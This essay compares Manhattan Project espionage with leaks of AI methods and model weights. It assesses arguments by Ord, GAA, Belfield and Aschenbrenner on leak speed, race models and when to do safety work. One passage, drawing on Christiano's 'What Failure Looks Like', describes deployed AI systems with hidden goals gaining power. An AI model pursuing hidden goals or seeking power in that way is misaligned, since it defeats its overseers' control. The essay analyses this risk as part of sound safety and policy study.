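Ord argues against a plan to make AI more powerful first and to work on safety and control just before it reaches "strong general intelligence". He doesn't say who proposed it. The plan has some appeal, because researchers would know by then what kind of system they had to make safe, and a project with a long lead could pause to do the work. His case against it takes up one paragraph, which comes down to five steps:

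1. Los Alamos was about as secure as an AI project is likely to be.
2. Key ideas still leaked from the American and British programmes, roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough.
3. An AI project with the same security would leak at a similar rate.
4. Rival teams would therefore be "only just behind".
5. The leader would have almost no time for safety work at the end, so that work has to go on alongside the research that makes AI more powerful.

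Ord calls it a guess that spying will stay effective and hard to defend against. He also warns against treating the history of the bomb as a map for AI, and compares it to another traveller's account of "a nearby land".

### Whether an AI project could be more secure

Los Alamos was a fenced desert laboratory run by the army in wartime. Ord thinks secrets might be much harder to keep in peacetime or in a company. That seems right, because few AI companies could ask their staff to live as the scientists at Los Alamos did.

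A government could probably prevent leaks better than Los Alamos did, since Groves admitted that his security staff had not tried to root out disloyalty. But stricter screening could also have kept out people the project needed. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Harold Agnew, a Manhattan Project physicist who later directed Los Alamos, says that the idea of explosive lenses came to the laboratory with the British mission, which also brought Fuchs. Excluding the British would have kept out a spy, but the Americans might then have had to discover the lenses themselves. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States could have built a bomb during the war without British help. An AI project that turned away talented people to protect its lead could lose part of that lead by working more slowly.

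Securing a laboratory also does not protect information shared outside it. Cairncross got the summary of the MAUD report through a minister's office, and the spies' first reports on plutonium reached Moscow more than a year before Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos. An AI project that briefs officials or works with partners would have similar weak points.

### How fast the ideas leaked

Ord does not explain how he arrived at his range of two months to two years. The table below checks it, mostly against dates he gives elsewhere in his study. Where an idea has two possible starting dates, the table includes both.

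| Idea | When the Allies had it | When Moscow had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of the MAUD report | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Plutonium would work in a bomb | May 1940 in the United States; early 1941 in Britain | March 1943 | 34 months; about 2 years |
| A reactor can run on natural uranium | Lattice design in July 1939; working reactor in late 1942 | March 1943 | 44 months; about 3 months |
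| Implosion design | Main task at Los Alamos from summer 1944; tested July 1945 | Details by April 1945; full plan in October 1945 | About 8 months; 3 months |

The range holds if the count starts with the British for plutonium and with a working machine for the reactor. Both took nearly three years or more if counted from when anyone on the Allied side first had the idea.

These slow cases began before the Soviets were looking seriously. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Soviet researchers did not learn how far American and German nuclear work had advanced until they read a *New York Times* article in 1940. Once Fuchs was at Los Alamos, Moscow had details of the implosion design before the Americans had tested it. A few months is therefore a better estimate for an AI project that already has a spy inside, so this part of the argument is stronger than Ord's range suggests.

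The dates are biased, though, because they cover only ideas that leaked. The spies seem not to have conveyed how serious reactor poisoning was, since the Soviets recognised its importance only when the Americans cut it from the Smyth Report. The delays show how quickly an idea travels once someone passes it on, but not what share of a project's ideas leak.

### Whether spying needs communists

The main objection Ord considers is that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, perhaps for reasons that will not recur. It had invested heavily in spying and could recruit from communist groups abroad. One former student estimated that about 150 people belonged to communist cells at Cambridge alone. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, because appeals to "higher feelings" worked better.

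Ord thinks this objection has some merit, but it is weaker than it looks because the other powers barely tried. The Americans and British were partners and had little to gain from spying on the Soviets or the Japanese. Ord is surprised at how little they spied on Germany, which they feared most, and he finds few signs that German or Japanese spies achieved anything.

The Soviet laboratory in Moscow was so poorly hidden that when a visiting physicist got lost on the way, a local child told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". The Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union to exploit such poor security. How much information a project leaks depends on its rival's spying as well as its own security, and the Soviet Union, the only power known to have made a great effort to spy on a rival's bomb project, succeeded.

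Ord also replies that other beliefs could take the place of communism, such as a commitment to openness in technology. The Manhattan Project gives this reply only limited support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, believed that science should be completely open and wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, but he took his case to Roosevelt and Churchill, and the plan failed when Churchill refused. Hall's fear of an American monopoly was closer to what Ord has in mind, but Hall was also a communist.

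Somebody who believes in openness is also more likely to publish a secret than to give it to one government. The leader would then at least know that the secret was out, whereas the Americans did not know about Fuchs's leaks for years. A published idea can also go unnoticed, as the American paper on neptunium did in Moscow, while a spy delivers a secret to somebody who has asked for it. A belief in openness could therefore cause leaks, but probably not the steady, hidden kind that the Soviets benefited from, which national loyalty, blackmail or money might cause. A rival company can also hire people who know the secrets.

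A project can lose its secrets through only a few disloyal people. Los Alamos had four known spies: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. If people decide independently whether to spy, and a project with the same mix of people would have four spies on average, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98 per cent. If sympathy for the rival were half as common, the chance would still be 86 per cent, and if it were a tenth as common, 33 per cent. Having far fewer people who know the key ideas would lower the chance in the same way. The objection therefore holds only if an AI rival's sympathisers are much rarer than communists were in the 1940s, or if the project is much smaller.

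### From a leaked design to a working bomb

The weakest step in Ord's argument is the inference from the leak to the claim that rivals would be only just behind. Right after the argument, he reprints some dates from Bostrom's table, including those of the first American and Soviet bombs, but he does not explain how the four-year gap between them fits his claim.

He also does not calculate how long the Soviets took to use what they had received. According to Atomic Archive, Beria had the full plan in October 1945, three months after Trinity and 46 months before the Soviet test. Those three months are about 6 per cent of the 49-month lag, and the Soviets spent the rest turning the plan into a bomb. Moscow already had some details in April 1945, more than four years before the test.

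The plan was detailed enough to use. Agnew told the National Security Archive's interviewer that he understood Fuchs had handed over a complete drawing of the Nagasaki bomb, with the lens design, the mass of plutonium and the dimensions. The Soviets also had people who could understand it. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, describes a strong prewar school of nuclear physics that had Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Some of its physicists had trained at Cambridge.

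The Soviets lacked uranium and a plutonium industry, and even with stolen papers they had the usual trouble with new plants. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the Russian author Kruglov, Holloway mentions start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant.

Britain is a useful comparison because its scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos. Even so, it did not test a bomb until October 1952, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, more than seven years after Trinity and three years after the Soviet Union. Knowing how the bomb worked was not enough to put a country close behind the United States. Britain had less money and urgency than the Soviet Union under Stalin, so the technical work might have been done faster.

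Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", which takes a lot of money or labour. All the scientific work of the Manhattan Project, theoretical and practical, made up 8 per cent of its cost. Spies can steal insight, but the Soviets still had to do most of the grind themselves. Ord does not apply this distinction to his argument about AI.

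### When a leak would put an AI rival close behind

A simple formula shows what the argument needs. Let *d* be the time an idea takes to leak and *u* the time a rival then needs to use it. The rival is at most *d* + *u* behind, or less if it finds the idea on its own. If the leader needs a time *S* for safety work at the end, it can finish before the rival catches up only if

*S* < *d* + *u*

Ord in effect sets *u* close to zero. Even then, he estimates that *d* can be as long as two years, which is more than "almost no lead time". His conclusion therefore also depends on how long the safety work takes, which he does not estimate.

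Suppose that the leader's safety work takes 18 months and the key idea leaks after three. If the rival can use the idea at once, it catches up 15 months before the safety work is done. If it needs a year, it catches up three months before the work is done. If it needs 46 months, as the Soviets did, the leader finishes the work 31 months before the rival catches up.

An AI rival could use an idea quickly if it already had the computing hardware, data and experienced staff, and lacked only a method that could be written down. It would also have to see why the method mattered, which Moscow failed to do with the MAUD summary. The implosion design suggests how quickly a rival could use such a method. Los Alamos made implosion its main task in the summer of 1944 and tested the bomb about a year later. If the Soviets had already had plutonium in October 1945, they could probably have copied the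 finished design faster. An AI company that has competed with the leader all along is more like a Soviet Union that already had plutonium than the real one.

Some ideas also reduce the industrial effort a project needs. According to Ord, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to separate uranium isotopes about 50 times more efficiently than other methods after the war. The improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering. If spies had stolen an idea like this during the war, it would have helped even a country with little industry. The AI equivalent would be a way to train an equally good model with far less computing power.

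A rival that first has to buy chips and build data centres would be slower, even with a complete description of the leader's methods, though it might avoid some of that delay by stealing a finished model. Hardware was a much smaller obstacle in 2016, so Ord had better reason then to treat a leaked idea as almost as good as a finished system. By the time his study appeared, the assumption was still reasonable for the leader's best-equipped competitors but not for everyone else.

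### The case for early safety work if ideas are slow to use

If AI ideas take years to use, the leader may have time for safety work at the end. Relying on that time would still be risky, because the leader may misjudge its lead as the Americans did. In a foreword to Shamberg's study, Colonel Raymond Franck writes that the American policy of containing the Soviet Union assumed a Soviet bomb was about a decade away. A programme that had saved its most important work for the second half of that decade would have been too late. Successful spies make this mistake more likely, because they shorten the lead without the leader noticing.

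The Manhattan Project also did some of its own safety work early. In the summer of 1942, three years before Trinity, Edward Teller raised the danger of igniting the atmosphere, and he and his colleagues immediately did calculations that reassured them. They did not need a finished bomb for this. If the results had been alarming, they would have had time to change course, which would have been much harder in July 1945, when the test was ready and they were trying to end a war.

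But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because scientists had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing. Ord therefore doubts that the wartime calculation was reliable enough for such a grave risk, especially since secrecy had prevented outside review. Castle Bravo also partly supports the plan he rejects, since the mistake became clear only in a test of a real device. Some AI safety problems may likewise become visible only in a powerful system, which is a reason to leave some safety work until the end, but not to postpone all of it.

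Ord does not mention that safety methods can leak too. Spies who can copy a project's methods for building powerful AI can also copy its methods for controlling it, and the project could publish the control methods anyway. A rival that cared about its own safety would then have a reason to use them. If the leading project puts off safety research until the end, its rivals can learn how to build a dangerous system years before the project has any safety methods for them to copy.

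## A 2021 study of nuclear espionage and the secrets an AI spy could carry

How much a rival can copy depends partly on the kind of knowledge its spies try to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which its author posted in 2021 under the initials GAA, is the fullest early treatment of this question. GAA sorts the atomic secrets by how easily a spy could pass them on, looks for similar secrets in AI, and asks whether stealing them would make an AI catastrophe more likely. GAA adds that governments may deliberately imitate the Manhattan Project, which would make AI projects resemble it more closely.

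### Designs, engineering detail and tacit knowledge

Abstract designs are the easiest secrets to pass on. GAA's atomic example is the implosion design, whose principle takes a few sentences to explain. The AI equivalent would be an algorithmic insight, an idea someone can write down about how to build or train an AI system. One example is the transformer, the network design that most language models now use. Google researchers explained it in a short paper in 2017, so if Google had kept it secret, a single spy could have smuggled it out.

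Engineering detail takes many more pages. Fuchs and Hall reported on ways to separate uranium isotopes, and McNutt supplied designs of the Oak Ridge plant. In AI, such detail would include how to process training data and how to keep thousands of chips working together. GAA quotes Gwern Branwen, a writer who defends the scaling hypothesis, warning anyone trying to repeat such work to "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes".

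Tacit knowledge is know-how gained from practice that is hard to write down. For AI, GAA gives the example of research "taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has described how a doctoral student picks up an adviser's judgement over several years by suggesting problems and watching the adviser's face for disgust or excitement. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reports that at Berkeley professors have better taste than advanced students, who have much better taste than beginners. GAA leaves open whether the world's best researchers have a similar lead over their closest competitors.

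The atomic case offers less evidence about tacit knowledge. The Soviets had trouble starting up their plutonium reactor even with stolen papers, probably in part because nobody there had run one before. A spy who moved to the rival country could bring such experience, but GAA notes that the Soviets did not fully trust Koval and Seborer after they arrived in Moscow. An AI company can avoid this problem by openly hiring its rival's staff. GAA also suggests that spies might try to put tacit knowledge into words, but it is hard to see how they would do this for taste, for example.

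Many real secrets mix these kinds of knowledge. The implosion principle is abstract, but a working bomb also needed lenses with exact shapes and dimensions. American officials in the late 1940s disagreed about which kind mattered more. According to GAA, Groves wanted above all to protect the most technical secrets, while critics of the Smyth Report thought that even a general outline of the American programme would save the Soviets time. Gordin sided mostly with the critics. A rival gains most from the outline until it has chosen the right approach, and then it needs the details.

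### Whether scaling makes spying less important

The value of these secrets depends on how AI progresses. The scaling hypothesis is that existing methods will lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, once networks, data and computing power are large enough. If that is true, according to GAA, AI developers lack only the hardware and the will to pay for it, and no stolen algorithm is likely to matter as much as the implosion design did. In GAA's view, ideas about data and about assembling large amounts of hardware would still be worth stealing. If the hypothesis is false, someone still has to make a breakthrough, which a spy could give to a rival.

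Since 2021, AI companies have built much larger models, which are much more capable, as the hypothesis predicts. But new ideas have also mattered. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its own method. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown that a spy stole the method. The episode counts against the idea that scaling leaves no important algorithms to discover. It also suggests that a spy may gain little by stealing an idea that a capable rival can reconstruct within months.

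Scaling can even make a stolen idea more valuable, though GAA treats insight and scale mainly as alternatives. A method that halves the cost of training saves $500,000 on a run that would have cost $1 million, but $500 million on one that would have cost $1 billion.

The larger problem for GAA's claim is that a finished AI model is none of these three kinds of knowledge. It consists of model weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware can run the model. If the scaling hypothesis is true, the leader will have spent enormous sums on training, and a thief could take the result without that expense. The atomic spies could not steal anything equivalent. Nunn May gave the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but a bomb needs kilograms. Scaling may therefore make stolen ideas less important and stolen models more important.

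Model weights are also hard to protect. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes five levels of security that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, defined for advanced AI models. The lowest keeps out hobby hackers, while the highest, level 5, would have to withstand the best cyber-espionage organisations, which can have more than 1,000 staff. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI companies at level 2 or 3 and suggests that reaching level 5 could take five years of research. These rough judgements imply that a determined government could steal a model without recruiting anyone like Fuchs.

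A stolen model would not include the knowledge needed to build the next one, so a thief who wanted to keep up would have to steal again or learn the methods. GAA adds that protecting information can make hardware controls more effective, because the Western hold on uranium would have worked better if spies had not helped the Soviets take the plutonium route.

### Why somebody might spy on an AI project

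Most of the atomic spies believed in communism, and no ideology today attracts so many educated people to a foreign government. GAA predicts that nationalism will be a more common motive for AI spies. Its example is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in his country's bomb programme. An employee of a private AI company might likewise think it patriotic to help a company in their home country. A government could also force its citizens or companies to help. GAA warns that looking for such spies could easily lead to racism or xenophobia.

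Some AI researchers and programmers believe that software should be open to everyone, and GAA thinks this could lead a few of them to leak secrets. Ord makes a similar suggestion, but in both cases the belief is more likely to lead people to publish openly than to spy.

Money should be a stronger motive for AI spies than it was for atomic spies. GAA argues that an atomic spy risked decades in prison or death, so only irrational or desperate people would have done it for the pay. Employees of private companies face smaller penalties, and most people already work for money. The argument holds for an employee who takes ideas to a competitor and mainly risks being fired or sued. It is less convincing for someone who steals for a foreign state, because American law allows up to fifteen years in prison, a year more than Fuchs's sentence. Private companies may still be easier to penetrate because,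 as GAA notes, they have nothing like the government's security clearance system.

According to GAA, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the people on the Manhattan Project spied for the Soviets, but some of those spies had unusually good access. An AI company's secrets may therefore not be safe even if nearly all its staff are loyal. GAA also predicts that spying will help countries that are behind more than those that are ahead. The United States would therefore probably lose more than it gained from spying if its main rival were China, though some American companies could gain by spying on each other.

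### The Korean War and the value of a small gain

GAA's estimate that espionage saved the Soviets two to three years is somewhat higher than the evidence supports. But GAA argues that a shorter saving could have mattered, and that the Soviets could have benefited even if they saved no time. The spies made them more confident that they would soon have a working bomb, and such confidence can make a government more aggressive towards its enemy.

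The evidence for this comes from the Korean War. GAA writes that in 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he supported one, partly because he thought Soviet atomic weapons would keep the Americans out. The invasion began in June 1950, just under ten months after the Soviet test. If espionage brought the test forward by more than ten months, then without espionage the invasion would have had to come before the test or wait for it.

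GAA concludes that the Korean War might have started later or not at all. This is possible, but Stalin had other reasons to change his mind between 1948 and 1950, since the communists had won the civil war in China and the Americans had withdrawn their troops from South Korea. Given those reasons, we can't conclude from this case that the particular year mattered, though it does show how a year could.

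### A model of a race between two AI teams

To judge whether spying would make AI more dangerous, GAA relies mainly on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

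Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which the follower values at *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then succeed with about that probability, so trying to win is worth almost *s* − Δ. The follower prefers to accept defeat if

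*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead makes the leader safer, and greater enmity makes it less safe.

Suppose enmity is 0.5. With a large lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. With a small lead of 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. If the leader with the small lead kept its safety at 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.7. The follower would value winning that way at almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 for accepting defeat, so it would overtake. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, and the two would keep making cuts until the leader reached 0.2.

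### How spying could raise the risk

In the model, spies who steal methods raise the follower's capability and so reduce the lead. GAA also predicts that spying will increase enmity. The table below shows these effects separately and together, starting from a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
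|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spying | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Spies reduce the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Spying increases enmity | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |

The same team wins in every row. In this version of the model, spying that leaves the leader ahead makes the leader take more risks without letting the follower win. GAA therefore concludes that people who worry about AI safety may have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't care which project wins.

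GAA also mentions a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which a close race can be safer than a very uneven one. A follower that is far behind and strongly dislikes the leader may feel that abandoning safety is its only chance of winning. A spy who helped it catch up could therefore make it more cautious. In the 2013 model, abandoning safety would not help such a follower, because the team with the higher score always wins and a team that is far enough behind cannot win even with no precautions. Real projects depend partly on luck, so a follower that is far behind might well take the chance.

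GAA argues that the increase in enmity would outweigh this benefit, since it raises the risk in both models. Nobody has measured either effect, so this is a judgement about their relative size. It also depends on the claim that spying increases enmity, which some of GAA's readers doubted.

### What the teams know about each other

GAA's third reason to expect spying to raise the risk is that it tells teams more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. But a real AI project already knows a lot about itself, so a spy would mostly add knowledge of its rival. In the model, that extra knowledge sometimes lowers the risk.

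The table below gives the risk for two teams with enmity of 0.5, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is small, a team gains more by abandoning safety than it could by being more skilled, but skill matters more as µ grows.

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
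|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that learns its rival's capability as well as its own faces a lower risk of disaster in the first two rows and a slightly higher risk in the last. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and when skill matters a great deal, both teams are rarely weak at once. When the teams know both capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. GAA's third reason therefore holds only in some races.

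The model also assumes that both teams are equally well informed, whereas a spy normally informs only one side. The Soviets knew a great deal about Los Alamos, while the Americans knew so little about the Soviet programme that the 1949 test surprised them.

One of GAA's readers also pointed out that a leader can justify being careful only if it knows it is ahead, and that without spies it might have to assume its rivals are just as advanced. GAA answered that a project can keep its techniques secret without hiding its achievements. The Manhattan Project hid both, but an AI race could have secret methods and well-known results. Teams would then know the size of the lead without spying, and spies would mainly reduce it. The reader asked how anyone could make sure that companies disclosed their achievements honestly. Outsiders can partly check by testing released models, but they can't test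 a model that a company keeps to itself.

### Whether spying makes rivals more hostile

Another objection from GAA's readers was that governments routinely spy on one another, even on allies, and make a show of anger when they catch a spy. Companies can be furious about industrial espionage without competing any harder. On this view, the real enmity in an AI race would come from wanting to own the results, or from believing that an AI obedient to the other side would be worse than one with random goals. Armstrong and colleagues' model excludes such extreme hatred (enmity greater than 1), in which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory.

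GAA replied that governments expect a certain amount of spying and hardly react when they find it, but that discovering an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive job can greatly increase enmity. The fall in American support for international control after the spy news of February 1946 is some evidence for this, though the news was only one of several possible causes.

The objection is stronger under the model's definition of enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A company may be angry that a rival stole its methods without thinking that the rival's success would be terrible for the world. But a government could reasonably conclude from a serious theft that its rival is dishonest and would abuse a powerful AI. GAA's claim is therefore more convincing for countries than for companies.

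### Whether such a narrow model can guide policy

One reader objected to using game theory here at all. In the model, teams can only choose how careful to be. But a government that believed a rival was about to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI could attack that rival, cut off its supplies or have its work banned. A company could use dirty tricks, and a government with no AI project of its own might intervene. The reader argued that a model that leaves out even one important move can be badly wrong. Some of these moves might be about as dangerous as the AI.

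Another reader answered that such scepticism would rule out almost any guess about the future. The critic replied that the complaint applied only to game theory, and that a lack of useful predictions would not make it wrong. GAA found the point about moves outside the model interesting but was not sure it was correct. The model is still useful for checking an argument, because it shows the assumptions under which a small lead makes the leader careless. But a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on catching spies, since nobody knows the real value of Δ, *e* or µ. The model also doesn't cover a government that might bomb its rival's data centre.

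### Racing a rival that is not there

Spies can also discover that a rival is not racing. Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), points out that the scientists who urged the United States to build the atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. By his account, the Germans decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, their leading nuclear physicist, also could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans went on to build a bomb, although they did not need it to deter a German one.

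Belfield thinks accurate information in 1942 could have prevented a dangerous escalation, and he lists espionage among the ways governments could check whether a rival is racing to build advanced AI. This is a good objection to GAA's conclusion. The teams in the 2013 model may lack information, but they are never systematically wrong about their rivals. Suppose a team leads by 0.4 but believes it leads by only 0.1. With enmity of 0.5, it will choose safety of 0.2 when its real lead would allow 0.8. A spy who corrected the mistake would reduce the risk of disaster from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

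Information might have to arrive early to have this effect, because a government that has already built the factories and hired the people may find new reasons to continue. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. No other scientist left for this reason. Officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was going, but one reader of Belfield's post pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information.

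Belfield's other main example ends similarly. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Secrecy had helped the mistake persist, and the new estimate was itself so secret that few people could read it. Belfield accepts that the Americans did not slow their missile programme when they learned the truth.

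Governments can also underestimate a rival, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. A reader criticised Belfield for mostly choosing cases in which people overestimated a rival, and he replied that he was describing a danger, not claiming it was the usual pattern. He also thinks the atomic scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. A spy's report that Germany had no serious bomb programme might not have reassured the Americans in 1942, since the programme could have been somewhere the spy had not looked.

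GAA's distinction between techniques and achievements helps reconcile the two arguments. Spies who steal techniques reduce the leader's advantage, while spies who report how far a rival has got can prevent a needless race. A government could not easily allow only the second kind of spying, because someone inside a project can often see both its techniques and its achievements. Fuchs told the Soviets both that the Americans were about to test a bomb and how to build one.

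### The costs of secrecy and vetting

GAA favours preventing espionage, but the obvious ways of doing so could also make AI more dangerous. People who worry about such risks often prefer secrecy, which GAA traces partly to a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg on the "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each release a dangerous piece of information, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If ten researchers have the same information and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

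This is a reason for researchers to defer to one another, but GAA notes that it can be outweighed. Secrecy makes a technology harder to understand, and so harder to control. GAA suggests this may have happened in the early Cold War, when the United States built a huge stock of hydrogen bombs without seriously studying how catastrophic a war with them would be.

AI systems are already hard to understand. GAA draws on Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes how companies under competitive pressure might deploy AI systems whose real goals they don't know, and how those systems could then gain power. To prevent this, researchers may need interpretability methods for working out what is happening inside a neural network. If a company hides its models from outsiders, fewer people can look for hidden goals or check its claims about safety.

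Secrecy would not stop the company's own researchers from studying its models, and the company could give selected outsiders supervised access. But each person with access could leak information, so the company would have to choose between tighter security and more thorough checking. Secrecy may also keep safety concerns from reaching other projects, and GAA warns that, as with the atomic secrets, the rules may last much longer than intended.

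GAA quotes three conditions from Wellerstein under which a field might have good reason to keep information secret. Other people must be unlikely to discover the information, its possible harms must be large compared with its benefits, and somebody must be able to control it effectively. Many algorithmic insights fail the first condition, since several groups often reach the same idea at about the same time. The weights of a dangerous model meet it much better, because nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers independently. A company could therefore guard its weights closely while saying much about how its models behave and what it has done to make them safe.

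Vetting employees has a different drawback. A conscientious project that rejects people with suspect backgrounds may lose talented researchers to a rival that cares less about both spying and safety. GAA's example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations of spying. He went on to build missiles for China.

In the race model, such a move shrinks the lead by twice the researcher's contribution, because it makes the leader weaker and the follower stronger. If a researcher who adds 0.05 to a team's capability moves from the leader to the follower, a lead of 0.4 shrinks to 0.3. With enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 40 per cent, as it did when spies reduced the lead by the same amount.

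## Bomb designs and model weights: Situational Awareness and its critics

GAA cautioned that strict vetting would drive good researchers to less careful rivals, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, still recommended it. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. In the chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he warns that American companies are about to lose their most valuable secrets to China.

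Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford also expect spies to get into an American project, and they conclude that the United States should not race at all.

### Aschenbrenner's case for state-level security

Aschenbrenner wants to protect model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the algorithmic insights that companies keep to themselves. He describes a finished model as just "a large file on a computer" and compares its theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Algorithmic secrets are more like blueprints. He thought stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, would do China little good. But companies were already working out the methods for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, so those methods needed protection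 at once.

He also estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much compute, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. He thinks American limits on chip exports perhaps triple Chinese companies' compute costs, so leaking a single year's progress would cancel the effect of the limits.

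Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. He thinks a lead of one to two years would give the United States reasonable time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would give it none. Ord also worried about lost time, but he took the leaks for granted and wanted safety work to start early, whereas Aschenbrenner wants to stop the leaks.

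Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the graphite measurement that Fermi kept secret. He writes that the Germans' wrong figure, which they could not check against Fermi's, ultimately doomed their bomb project. This is a stronger claim than Weart's cautious conclusion, and a correct Soviet measurement had already been published. The example also involves Germany, whose spies achieved very little. The chapter leaves out Fuchs and the other atomic spies, although their success is the obvious objection to what Aschenbrenner proposes.

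*Situational Awareness* proposes something close to a modern Los Alamos. Data centres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave, and nobody could run code without several people's approval. The essay cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights from private companies that did everything they could to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the risk below ten per cent. An AI Frontiers article on protecting AI models also opens with Los Alamos, describing it as a place that demanded total secrecy. Los Alamos had at least four spies, so a government AI project would have to be much more secure than Los Alamos was.

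Aschenbrenner has a good reason to think the secrets could be kept. When he wrote, thousands of people had access to the most important ones, but he believed that only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. By GAA's figures, fewer than one in a thousand people on the Manhattan Project spied. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is about 86 per cent among 2,000 people (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) but about 5 per cent among 50. He also points to trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

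However, the calculation is too optimistic about the people who matter most. Fuchs's job required him to understand implosion and isotope separation, so he would have been among the 50. Sympathy for the Soviet Union was also more common among leading physicists than among construction workers at Oak Ridge.

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind on dozens of tests. Such a short gap fits his prediction but doesn't show that theft was the cause, because Chinese companies could also have caught up through their own discoveries, published research and the outputs of American models.

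### Why the critics reach the opposite conclusion

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions of people who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, much like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that perfect security is impossible, because people make mistakes, have political convictions, take bribes and give in to threats. They give one sentence of historical evidence, that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

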